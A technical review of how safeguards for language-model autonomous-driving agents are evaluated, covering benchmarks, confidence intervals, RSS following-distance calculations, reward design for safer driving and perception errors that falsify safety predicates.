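The vehicle study usefully compares the agent with a person, but it is too small to support firm conclusions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| Condition | Collisions in 20 trials | 95% interval for the collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver, live | 7 | 18% to 57% |
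| DriveLM, graded offline | 13 | 43% to 82% |
| DriveLM with GuardAD, graded offline | 8 | 22% to 61% |

The intervals overlap heavily. If GuardAD had no effect, two independent sets of 20 trials with this many collisions would differ by five or more collisions about one time in five. The result is compatible both with GuardAD matching the human driver and with it being much worse.

The three conditions were not tested in the same way either, since only the human drove and DriveLM saw recordings. Zhang and colleagues counted any stop command in the 2.5 seconds before the annotated collision time as a success. GuardAD could only add stop commands, so it could hardly make the result worse. A device that called for stops at random would also have lowered the collision rate, and one that always called for a stop would have reduced it to 0%.

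Another problem is that at least six of DriveLM's 13 collisions came from recordings without a real collision, since the human avoided the pedestrian in 13 trials. The annotated time in those cases must be an estimate. If the human braked in those recordings, DriveLM also saw images from a car that was already slowing down.

### Benchmarks that let the car drive

Better evidence requires tests in which the agent's actions have consequences. Three recent benchmarks provide such tests, each useful for a different part of the problem.

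Bench2ADVLM is built for agents that answer in text. Besides success rate and driving score, it measures speed relative to other traffic, smoothness, and five skills, which are merging, overtaking, emergency braking, yielding and obeying signs. To make the dangerous routes, the benchmark prompts the agent under test to describe what is happening, what could influence the next few seconds and what it should do. Another language model turns the answers into a new scenario. This targets each agent's weaknesses as described in its answers, but may leave out hazards that the agent fails to detect.

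Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, took more care to isolate causes. They built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes, 219 metres long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination, but one contains a single unfamiliar change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a lorry blocking both lanes. A drop in performance between the two can then only come from the change (or from chance). *BLUE* (2026) writes the drop for any measure M as

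100 · (M_changed − M_familiar) / M_familiar

SimLingo completed 79.3% of the familiar routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, a relative drop of 30.6%. Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average. Fail2Drive also combines the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) into a harmonic mean, 2 · DS · SR / (DS + SR), which stays low if either is low.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also wrote a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal information. It completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them can be completed. This check matters especially for safeguards, because stopping at an obstacle no driver could pass is not a failure.

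NavSafe-∞ is more realistic but offers less of this control. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) describes it as containing 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories, reconstructed from real driving logs as photorealistic simulations. The benchmark reports driving score, success rate, efficiency, comfort and separate scores for different abilities. It averages only ten scenarios per category, so its results can provide only weak evidence about any single kind of hazard.

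### Averages can hide the failures

A driving score is convenient for ranking systems, but the same average can come from many small flaws or a few crashes. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives, deals with this partly through its formula, which *DriveDPO* gives as

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Here NC stands for no at-fault collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply the other terms, so leaving the drivable area reduces the whole score to zero.

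Sural and Rajkumar used this to count the worst failures directly. Their DriveSafer method, applied to a planner without a language model, raised the average NAVSIM score only from 88.1 to 90.3, but it cut the number of zero scores from 653 to 340 out of 12,146 scenes. Departures from the drivable area fell from 448 to 154. Subtracting these leaves 205 other zero scores before and 186 after, a fall of just 9%. As with GuardAD, most of the large overall improvement came from reducing the errors that the method was designed to address.

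An average score can improve while collisions become more frequent. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, a method that uses predictions of trajectory quality raised one planner's mean score on 100 simulated scenes and made it leave the road less often, but collision rates rose slightly.

### False alarms and stalls

Collision counts have the opposite weakness, because a car can avoid collisions by not moving. The version of GuardAD that forced a cautious action after every violation had a judged accident rate of 28.74%, compared with 35.61% for the normal version, but GPT-4o's score for its driving answers fell from 52.21% to 38.16%. Judged by accidents alone, the forced version would seem the better safeguard. *AutoAgent0* found something similar in closed-loop driving, where a rule check on its own prevented most collisions but slightly lowered route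 success.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) argues that tests should measure the quality of a safeguard's interventions as well as success at the task. Its author runs a company, STATE16, and may have a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument holds up regardless. For each proposed action, a test can record whether the action was safe and whether the safeguard allowed it. When the safeguard allows an unsafe action, Or calls this a silent failure, because the system continues as if nothing were wrong. A safe action that the safeguard rejects is a false alarm.

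Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms. DriveLM with GuardAD takes 1.77 seconds per decision on average, so it makes about 2,000 decisions an hour. If the safeguard wrongly rejected 1% of them, the agent would have to reconsider a harmless decision about 20 times an hour. If it braked suddenly each time, the safeguard would create a new danger for the cars behind.

Accident-only datasets such as VRU-Accident cannot measure unnecessary interventions, because every scene contains a reason to intervene. Fail2Drive is better suited because some of its changed routes contain things the driver should ignore, such as roadworks in the next lane or a crowd on the pavement. SimLingo and one other model drove about 10% slower on these routes, though they usually still completed them. Researchers could run the same routes with and without a safeguard and count the additional stops.

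Evaluations should count stalls separately from collisions, so that a car that brakes correctly for an obstacle and then waits until time runs out is not grouped with one that hits it. The *AutoAgent0* study ends a simulated route after 180 seconds and records how often recovery planning starts per kilometre, which helps distinguish a safeguard that resolves a problem from one that keeps interrupting the agent.

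### Finding the cause by replacing a part

Counting outcomes more carefully still does not show which part of the system failed. Researchers can test this more directly in a simulator, where the exact position of every object is available. They can replace one component's output with the true answer, rerun the same routes, and see which failures disappear.

*AutoAgent0* reports that its system completed 83.4% of Fail2Drive routes with its normal perception, and 90.3% when the rule check and recovery planner received the simulator's true scene instead. Perfect scene information therefore removed about 42% of the remaining failures. The other 58% must have had other causes, such as a poor choice of manoeuvre or a situation without a suitable recovery action.

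Fail2Drive provides a clearer case because one of its planners, PlanT 2.0, always receives the true positions of objects. PlanT's success rate still fell from 85.0% on familiar routes to 58.0% on changed ones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left only the large warning sign, PlanT's combined score fell from 100 to 0. A better object detector could not have helped, since PlanT already had the obstacle's true position.

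Replacing one part at a time can miss failures that two parts cause together. Suppose the detector misses a cyclist and the parser turns "slow down" into a command to hold speed. Correcting either one alone leaves the car on a collision course, so a researcher who tried only single replacements might conclude that neither mattered. The percentages from different replacements therefore need not add up to 100%.

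### What a run without failures can prove

A safeguard may eventually pass every trial, and it is tempting to treat that as proof of safety. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the answer is approximately

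p = 3 / n

If DriveLM with GuardAD had avoided the pedestrian in all 20 trials, its true collision rate could still have been as high as about 15% (14% by exact calculation). A perfect result on all 280 NavSafe-∞ scenarios would only show that the failure rate is below about 1.1%, and after a perfect result on the ten scenarios of one category, the rate could still be as high as about 26%. Showing that fewer than one situation in 10,000 ends in failure would take 30,000 trials without a failure.

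The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Ten runs of one route with nearly identical results are closer to one trial than to ten. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Benchmarks deliberately collect difficult scenes, so nobody can convert these rates into failures per kilometre of ordinary driving. As Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge, no amount of testing can cover every rare situation.

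### A test that would separate the four types

Existing tools are good enough to divide GuardAD's "others" class into narrower categories. A test could run in CARLA with pairs of routes like those in Fail2Drive, one with a hazard and one without. Researchers would first drop any route that the rule-based expert cannot complete. For every decision, they would save the instruction, the predicates, the agent's text, the action as the safeguard interpreted it, the control values and any revised answer.

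They would then repeat each failed route with the same traffic and the following replacements:

| Suspected cause | What to replace | What to look for in the saved data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate grounding error | Calculate the predicates from the simulator's true positions and speeds | A predicate had the wrong truth value before the failure |
| Instruction ambiguity | Use an instruction that fits only one manoeuvre, such as "turn right at the traffic lights" | The original instruction fitted several manoeuvres on the map |
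| Action parsing mismatch | Have a rule-based controller carry out the manoeuvre in the agent's text | The text, the checked action and the car's movement do not agree |
| Ego decision error | Make all three replacements at once | The failure remains, with no broken rule and no sudden move by another road user |

If exactly one of the first three replacements rescues a route, the failure probably started there. If several do, or if only a combination works, researchers should report a joint cause instead of assigning the case to one class. Ego decision errors need the combined run because replacing the agent's decision with an expert's would rescue almost any route, whatever had gone wrong. For the failures that remain, a further run could add the simulator's list of objects to the agent's prompt. If the agent then drives safely, it had probably misread the scene, but if it still fails, it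 has a problem with judgement.

Agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck, so each failed route also needs to be rerun several times with nothing replaced. Two people who do not know which safeguard was active should label any unclear cases. False alarms and stalls would be counted on the harmless routes.

Such a test would have to be larger than the current benchmarks. NavSafe-∞ has 280 scenarios, and Fail2Drive has 200 routes. GuardAD reduced ego decision errors from 13.0% to 10.6% of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction that small, researchers would need about 2,700 different routes per condition if they compared separate samples. They would need fewer if they ran both conditions on the same routes.

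## Ego decision errors

An agent can recognise every vehicle, sign and lane marking around it, obey every specific traffic rule, and still drive dangerously. It may follow the car in front too closely, pull into a gap that is too small, turn when the route does not require it, or pass a parked van too fast to stop if someone steps out from behind it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GuardAD reduced the number of these ego decision errors by only about a fifth.

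### Why no rule applies

Traffic law has exact rules for red lights but doesn't define exactly how careful a driver must be. For example, many traffic codes forbid following too closely but leave drivers and courts to decide how close is too close. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points to the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms and past court cases, so a programmer can't simply copy it from a written set of rules.

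Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car on a straight road with no sign or signal to obey. Both travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a gap of 15 metres. The gap stays the same, so GuardAD's predicates for "approaching" and "moving away" are both false. "There is a vehicle in front" is true, but it would also be true at 60 metres, and a rule that slowed the car whenever it was true would be useless in traffic.

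The check misses the other examples for different reasons. GuardAD builds its predicates from the front camera image, so they don't cover a faster car approaching from behind when the ego vehicle pulls out in front of it. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, the perception software doesn't detect anyone, so no pedestrian predicate is true. An unnecessary turn into a side street can be legal and still surprise the driver behind.

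The error can be large in the blind-spot case. Suppose someone could step out 15 metres ahead. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop. To stop within 15 metres, it would have to slow to about 33 km/h before anyone appeared.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their predicates and rules do not fully capture such errors, and they plan to add predicates for them.

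### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues introduced, replaces "too close" with a distance. It assumes that the car in front may suddenly brake hard. The car behind needs some time to respond, might even be accelerating during that time, and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The required gap is the difference between the two stopping distances:

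d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least the rear car will brake afterwards.
- b_max is the most the front car might brake.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. For two cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the calculation is:

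| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Required gap | | 40.4 m |

A gap of 15 metres is about 25 metres too short. In the formula's worst case, the ego vehicle would hit the other car about 2.2 seconds after it started to brake, at a speed difference of roughly 42 km/h.

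The required gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If both cars could brake equally hard and the ego vehicle did not accelerate before braking, it would need only the 10 metres it travels during the half-second response time, so 15 metres would be enough. But half a second is optimistic for a language-model agent. DriveLM with GuardAD takes an average of 1.77 seconds per decision, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 35 metres. Unless a faster system handles emergency braking, 15 metres is too little even if both cars brake equally hard. Using 1.77 seconds in the RSS formula, with the other values unchanged, raises the required gap to about 83 metres.

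RSS also defines what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too short. The car may keep driving for the response time without exceeding the acceleration limit, but must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way will never hit the car in front, as long as that car brakes no harder than b_max and does not reverse.

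RSS has four other common-sense rules: do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way by force, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. They cover most of the ego decision errors described above. For example, if the ego vehicle pulls out at 15 m/s in front of a car doing 20 m/s, the formula requires a gap of about 51 metres between them. An unnecessary turn is harder to cover, because RSS only prohibits a turn if it endangers somebody.

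### Good perception, poor decisions

Some apparent errors of judgement could be errors of perception. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) tested perception and judgement separately by asking vision-language models about objects, scenes and decisions in images from three driving datasets. Two experienced drivers labelled each of the 6,650 questions independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the six tasks.

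| Task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object that matters most | 67.5 | 62.9 | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| Identify an object's state | 73.7 | 74.4 | 68.2 | 59.3 |
| Choose the best action | 57.0 | 49.5 | 54.7 | 40.9 |
| Rate the risk of a given action | 51.9 | 55.1 | 38.2 | 35.5 |

The risk question has three answers (absolutely safe, moderate risk and extreme risk), so random guessing would score about 33%. Four of the 11 models in the main comparison scored below that. This is especially worrying for ego decision errors because an agent that cannot distinguish a moderate risk from a safe action has no basis for leaving a larger gap.

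These were general-purpose models, not driving agents, and newer models may do better. Each model also received a single front-camera image, which cannot show how fast anything is moving.

Better perception did not reliably go with better decisions. Tang and colleagues found that most correlations between task scores for the two Qwen models were between −0.2 and 0.2. This is only indirect evidence, because noise in individual answers can be enough to make correlations weak. A count of scenes in which a model identified the right object but chose the wrong action would be more convincing.

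The leading models did better on scenes that experts rated as high-risk. GPT-4.1 chose the best action in 71.8% of these scenes, compared with 57.0% overall, possibly because "slow down" is usually the right answer when the risk is high. Following a car at a steady speed looks harmless, so it may be one of the situations where these models do worse. Some small models did worse on high-risk scenes, with LLaVA 7B falling from 41.4% overall to 21.4%.

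Tang and colleagues also sorted flaws in the models' written reasoning into nine categories. Several concern judgement:

- In a logical reasoning error, the model may see the scene correctly but draw an invalid conclusion. An example would be "the car in front is not getting closer, so the gap is safe".
- In modality imbalance, the model relies too much on either the text or the image. It might follow the instruction "continue straight" and neglect a short gap that is visible in the image.
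- In decision boundary instability, a small change in the input causes a large change in the chosen action. The models were unstable in this way when they had to distinguish lane changes from turns.

Logical reasoning errors were the most common category for both Qwen models, the only two whose error distribution Tang and colleagues analysed. Overlooked visual details and hallucinations came next, so perception was still a major source of error. The labels describe what a model wrote, which may not be what determined its answer. Machine labelling adds uncertainty because the model that Tang and colleagues trained for it matched the human labels exactly in 65% of test cases and missed them entirely in 23%.

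A test with pairs of very similar images gives more direct evidence about decisions near a boundary. LLaVA 7B chose the right action for 44.6% of the individual images but never got both images in a pair right. If its successes were independent, it would have got both right in about 20% of pairs. One possible explanation is that the model gave the same answer to both images although the right answers differed. If so, its decisions failed to change when they should have, rather than changing too easily. An agent with this weakness might choose "keep speed" at 15 metres because that would be right at 45 metres. The best model, LLaVA 72B, got both images right in 21.4% of pairs, close to the 23% that independence would predict.

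### Noticing the danger too late

An agent can also have the correct position of every car and still fail to predict in time where one of them is going. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim et al., 2026) looked for this failure inside three kinds of driving model, none of them a language model. One was trained to imitate recorded drivers, another was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and the third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. All three received the positions of surrounding vehicles as data instead of camera images, so errors in object detection could not explain their mistakes.

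Jeon and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. They divided the area around the ego vehicle into an 8-by-8 grid and used the probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

Four, three and two seconds before collisions, the imitation model's internal signal for nearby vehicles was weak and spread out. It became concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second. That is usually too late, because a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs five seconds to stop. The reinforcement-learning model showed a similar pattern, although it had far fewer collisions to analyse.

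With more training data, the models got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but they still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were getting closer from those moving away. They also drove worse when Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier. This suggests that the models had learned to use other cars as a guide in ways that had little to do with avoiding them.

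To test whether the predictions affected the plan, Jeon and colleagues changed the internal activity that represented another vehicle's future position and used a second probe to read the ego vehicle's planned path. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model and 40 of 64 for SMART. The predictions therefore seem to influence planning, but the plan stayed the same in more than a third of cases, where better prediction alone might not have helped.

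Most of these interventions created an artificial conflict to see whether the plan would avoid it. Only 34 of the 181 cases tested whether correcting a real mistake improved the plan, and nobody ran the corrected plans in a simulator. Language-model agents may have the same weakness, but finding out would require probing them.

### Giving the checker distances and speeds

The most direct remedy is to add predicates about the ego vehicle's own safety margins. Time to collision, a common measure of these margins, is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. At equal speeds the gap never closes, so a limit on time to collision would permit a gap of 15 metres, or even one metre. Headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, detects that the vehicle is following too closely.

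The next table compares these measurements in four situations with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s. The last column uses the same RSS assumptions as before.

| Front car's speed and gap | "Approaching" predicate | Time to collision | Headway | Gap required by RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 15 m | False | None | 0.75 s | 40.4 m |
| 20 m/s, 45 m | False | None | 2.25 s | 40.4 m |
| 19 m/s, 60 m | True | 60 s | 3 s | 42.8 m |
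| 10 m/s, 45 m | True | 4.5 s | 2.25 s | 59.1 m |

The first and last situations are dangerous by the RSS standard. The "approaching" predicate misses the first and flags the third unnecessarily. A minimum headway of two seconds catches the first but misses the last, which a limit on time to collision could catch. A checker could combine both limits or just use the RSS distance.

This is probably the best place to start for following distance, because it needs no retraining and the calculation takes almost no time. But it makes the check more dependent on perception, since the software must estimate a distance in metres instead of just detecting a car. The check must also apply to the planned speed or trajectory, not just to the word "decelerate".

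Blind spots and unnecessary turns need their own predicates. One could compare the car's stopping distance with how far ahead the road is visible, and another could check whether the route includes the turn. Engineers would have to think of each predicate in advance.

The main drawback is excessive caution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a very high b_max covers more emergencies but causes extremely defensive driving. As b_max grows without limit, the formula treats the front car as stationary, and the required gap in the example rises from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap, a lane would carry about 1,600 cars an hour with the smaller gap and about 1,030 with the larger one. In mixed traffic, other drivers would also pull into the gap, and the ego vehicle would have to brake each time.

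The developers of RSS knew from the start that overly defensive cars would block traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends the model to systems that assist human drivers, lists agile driving among its goals for this reason. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the model's parameters, which would at least make the trade-off between caution and traffic flow a public decision.

### Learning from crashes

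Most driving data comes from ordinary, accident-free trips, so it contains few examples that show where driving becomes unacceptable. Crash reports could fill this gap. *The Case for Negative Data* (Patrikar, Sharma et al., 2025) uses about 1,400 reports from the US road safety agency NHTSA as a reference rather than as training data for a driving agent. When the system has to judge a proposed action, it looks up similar cases.

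A language model rewrites each report from the driver's point of view and divides it into descriptions of the car, the obstacles and the road. The system does the same with ordinary drives from nuScenes. It then finds the most similar cases and gives them to GPT-4o, which labels the proposed action unsafe, safe, or reasonable. "Reasonable" means the action is safe and a sensible driver would probably choose it.

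Patrikar and colleagues compared the answers with human labels for 1,275 combinations of scene and action, divided equally among the three classes:

| Information given to GPT-4o | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No past cases | 24% | 72% |
| Ordinary drives only | 27% | 68% |
| Ordinary drives and crash reports | 53% | 50% |

Without past cases, GPT-4o was overcautious and classified 37% of the reasonable actions as unsafe. Adding crash reports corrected much of this, but also made GPT-4o miss half of the unsafe actions. With 425 actions in each class, it recognised about 123 more reasonable actions and about 94 fewer unsafe ones than before. For a safeguard, this gain does not justify the loss, because missing an unsafe action can cause a crash, while rejecting a reasonable one often only delays the vehicle.

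Patrikar and colleagues found that many of the missed dangers occurred when the system retrieved no closely matching crash report. GPT-4o seemed to treat the lack of a match as a sign of safety. Adding more crash reports might help, as might instructing the model to think through what could go wrong in a scene when there is no close match for it.

Patrikar and colleagues also tested counterfactuals, meaning alternative actions the car could have taken. The system proposes several, looks up past cases for each, and then returns to the original action. Compared with a single look-up, this reduced the share of unsafe actions that GPT-4o labelled reasonable from 36% to 24%, while GPT-4o still recognised 53% of the reasonable ones. Each alternative takes more time, though, and they think the full system may be too slow for real-time driving. They suggest using it to review driving decisions afterwards.

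Training an agent directly on crash reports would be difficult because the reports contain text but not the camera footage the agent needs as input. Researchers can turn the reports into simulated crashes, but then they have to show that the simulations are realistic.

### Rewarding safer driving

Reinforcement learning can change the agent's judgement itself. Several recent language-model drivers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each scene, the model produces a group of possible trajectories, and a scoring function gives each one a reward r. The training signal for a trajectory is

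A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four trajectories score 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their signals are about −1.7, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7. Training makes the first less likely and the others more likely.

*FocusDrive* (2026) and *LaST-VLA* (2026) both use the NAVSIM driving score in their rewards. Although this score includes time to collision, it can fail to penalise following too closely, just as the predicates can. A car that stays 15 metres behind another at equal speed does not collide and has an infinite time to collision, so it can receive a full score. A car that drops back to 40 metres makes less progress. If its progress score falls from 1 to 0.9, its total falls to about 0.96, and GRPO will favour the car that follows too closely.

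A higher NAVSIM score after training is therefore weak evidence that an agent makes fewer ego decision errors. LaST-VLA also rewards trajectories that end close to the recorded driver's position. This could help if that driver kept a sensible distance.

*RefineDrive* (2026) describes a reward for a vision-language-action driver that puts more weight on safety margins. A trajectory that breaks a hard safety condition receives only a safety score S, which is higher if its margins are larger and its first violation comes later. A trajectory that meets all the conditions receives

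R = 2 + 0.5·S + 0.25·P

where P is the reward for progress. A car that gives up 0.1 of progress loses 0.025, so dropping back pays off if it raises S by more than 0.05. Whether it does depends on how S measures clearance. If the score stops rising once the gap exceeds a few metres, the agent still has no reason to leave 40.

*VILTA* (2026) explicitly rewards the ego vehicle for keeping a following distance that suits its speed, and applies a penalty that rises sharply when any vehicle comes too close. This comes closest to teaching the agent the missing rule, but someone still has to choose the right distance for each speed.

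Letting a language model write the reward is less promising. In tests reported in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), two methods that used reward code written by language models had collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930.

Outcome rewards can also reduce crashes without teaching the agent to anticipate them. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added signals from a vision-language model to the training of a driving policy that was not a language model. In the MetaDrive simulator's hardest setting, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but they found no evidence that the signals predicted collisions. They also warn that penalties for accidents can favour policies that make little progress.

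Retraining can damage skills the agent already has, too. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning neither guarantees safety nor prevents this forgetting. Their method leaves the original driving model unchanged and trains a separate correction:

new action = original action + g · correction

The switch g is 0 while the original model can continue safely. It becomes 1 when the original model would eventually crash the car but the car can still recover, and returns to 0 after the recovery. In 1,708 simulated scenarios from the nuPlan dataset, this switching reduced safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved driving performance. The theoretical guarantee requires exact knowledge of which situations are safe or recoverable, but the working version estimates this with neural networks.

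Guan and Li did not test a language-model agent, and their method may not correct the 15-metre gap. If the system predicts that the car in front will keep its speed, it can also predict that the original model will continue safely, so the switch stays at 0. The correction would then begin only after the front car braked, when there might not be enough room to stop.

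## Predicate grounding errors

Rules about distances and speeds only help if the software measures both correctly. Even a simpler rule, such as GuardAD's for an approaching cyclist, gives no protection if the software fails to recognise the cyclist in the camera images.

### From pixels to a truth value

Perception software typically takes about six steps to get from a camera image to a predicate's truth value, and any one of them can make the cyclist predicate false.

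| Step | What the software works out | How it could fail at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Which parts of the image contain a road user | Low sun washes out the cyclist and the software finds nothing |
| Classification | What kind of road user it is | The software labels the cyclist a pedestrian, so the cyclist rule does not apply |
| Position | Where the road user is relative to the car | It places the cyclist a metre too far right, outside the region straight ahead |
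| Tracking | Which detections in successive images belong together | It confuses two cyclists and calculates one motion from both |
| Motion estimate | How fast the gap is changing | An error in the distance makes the cyclist seem to move away |
| Threshold | Whether the values are high enough to count as true | The detector gives the cyclist a score of 0.48, but the software requires 0.50 |

The motion estimate is especially prone to error with a single camera, because the software must infer distance from cues such as apparent size. Suppose a cyclist 1.7 metres tall is 40 metres away and appears 42.5 pixels tall. A two-pixel error in that height changes the estimated distance by about two metres. If the car travels at 50 km/h and the cyclist at 18 km/h, the gap shrinks by 0.9 metres in a tenth of a second, which is less than the error.

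If each distance measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two metres, comparing two images taken a tenth of a second apart would wrongly show the cyclist moving away 38% of the time. This falls to 6% with half a second between the images, and to less than 0.1% with a full second. Tracking software therefore combines many images, but the car travels 14 metres during that full second.

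The same six steps can also falsely detect a cyclist. A bicycle on a roof rack or a reflection in a shop window may look enough like a cyclist to pass all six.

To repair such errors, engineers need to know which step failed. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates localisation errors, where a model fails to find the right object, from understanding errors, where it finds the object but misreads it. The benchmark has about 10,000 images of bad weather and crowded streets, and some questions come with a dot or box drawn on the image. If a model recognises a cyclist only with the dot, it probably had trouble finding the cyclist.

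### A missed cyclist and an imagined one

If the software misses a cyclist, the cyclist predicate is false and every action satisfies the cyclist rule, so the safeguard allows "hold speed" even though its logic is correct. Adding more rules about cyclists would not help if they all used the same predicate, and a mathematical proof that assumes correct perception does not cover this error either.

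If the software detects a cyclist who isn't there, the constraint becomes active on an empty road. GuardAD rejects "hold speed" and prompts the agent to choose again. The agent may have interpreted the images correctly the first time, but its prompt now contains a false warning. If it follows the warning, it brakes unnecessarily, and the driver behind has to react. GuardAD's memory doesn't necessarily filter out the error. With the illustrative weights used earlier, false detections of a cyclist at three of the last four steps activate the constraint just as reliably as correct ones.

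Both kinds of error can cause collisions. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles crossed its path. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct perception and 9,661 in which they altered the information that perception passed to the car's control software. Missed objects, blind regions, errors in direction, phantom objects and delays all significantly increased the odds of a collision. One kind of distance error, which they call linear drift, brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. Because they inserted the errors themselves, the results show how harmful each error is at one kind of junction, but not how often real perception software makes it.

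A safeguard offers less protection if it perceives the scene the same way the agent does. In the extreme case, it takes its predicates from the agent's description of the road, so the check misses any cyclist the description omits. GuardAD has separate perception software, but it relies on the same front camera as the agent, so glare could affect both.

Suppose the agent and the safeguard each miss 5% of cyclists. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25% of cyclists. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 2.6%. If the misses always coincide, both miss 5%, and the safeguard's perception detects none of the cyclists the agent misses. Deliberately altered inputs raise accident rates even with safeguards switched on.

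### Why more frames may not help

Using several frames seems an obvious solution. If a detector misses an object in 5% of frames and one detection in four frames is enough, then with independent misses the chance of missing the object altogether is

0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, or about 0.0006%

Misses in neighbouring frames usually have the same cause. A camera that takes ten images a second captures four frames in 0.4 seconds, and the sun, the dirt on the lens and the colour of a cyclist's jacket hardly change in that time. If every miss persists through the whole encounter, a detector that misses an object in 5% of single frames also misses it in 5% of encounters, however many frames it uses.

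Detection misses are probably neither fully independent between frames nor fully persistent, but even a small share of persistent misses largely determines the chance of missing a cyclist in every frame. Suppose the detector misses 1% of cyclists throughout the encounter, and the rest of its 5% miss rate is random from frame to frame. The chance of missing a cyclist in all four frames is then just over 1%, about 1,600 times what it would be if all misses were independent. Using 40 frames instead of four would barely reduce it.

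Accepting a single detection also increases false alarms. In the next table, the detector is assumed to miss a real cyclist in 5% of frames and report a nonexistent one in 1%.

| Detections required in four frames | Cyclists missed, independent errors | Cyclists imagined, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.0006% | 3.9% |
| At least two | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| At least three | 1.4% | 0.0004% |

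Requiring two detections is a sensible compromise if the errors are independent. If the errors persist from frame to frame, all three requirements give the same 5% miss rate and 1% false-detection rate. Engineers should measure misses per encounter as well as per frame, because a detector with a 95% success rate per frame could be excellent or dangerous, depending on how its misses are distributed across encounters.

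### What driving models miss and invent

Recent tests have found many errors of both kinds in vision-language models. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested ORION and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, all of which write out their reasoning before they drive. Each test scene in the CARLA simulator had clear weather, no other traffic and exactly one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. Three language models labelled the written reasoning by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a sample of 200.

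The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned a pedestrian in the car's lane, and how often it included something that wasn't there.

| Distance to pedestrian | ORION mentions the pedestrian | ORION invents something | Alpamayo 1.5 mentions the pedestrian | Alpamayo 1.5 invents something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 m | 38.5% | 71.8% | 75.9% | 19.4% |
| 10 to 20 m | 25.4% | 59.8% | 75.8% | 17.7% |
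| Under 10 m | 100% | 49.6% | 86.0% | 17.0% |

ORION's output mentioned the pedestrian reliably only within 10 metres. At the simulation's top speed of 8.5 m/s, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 13 metres to stop. All three models did much better with a stopped car in their lane, which their outputs mentioned at least 99% of the time.

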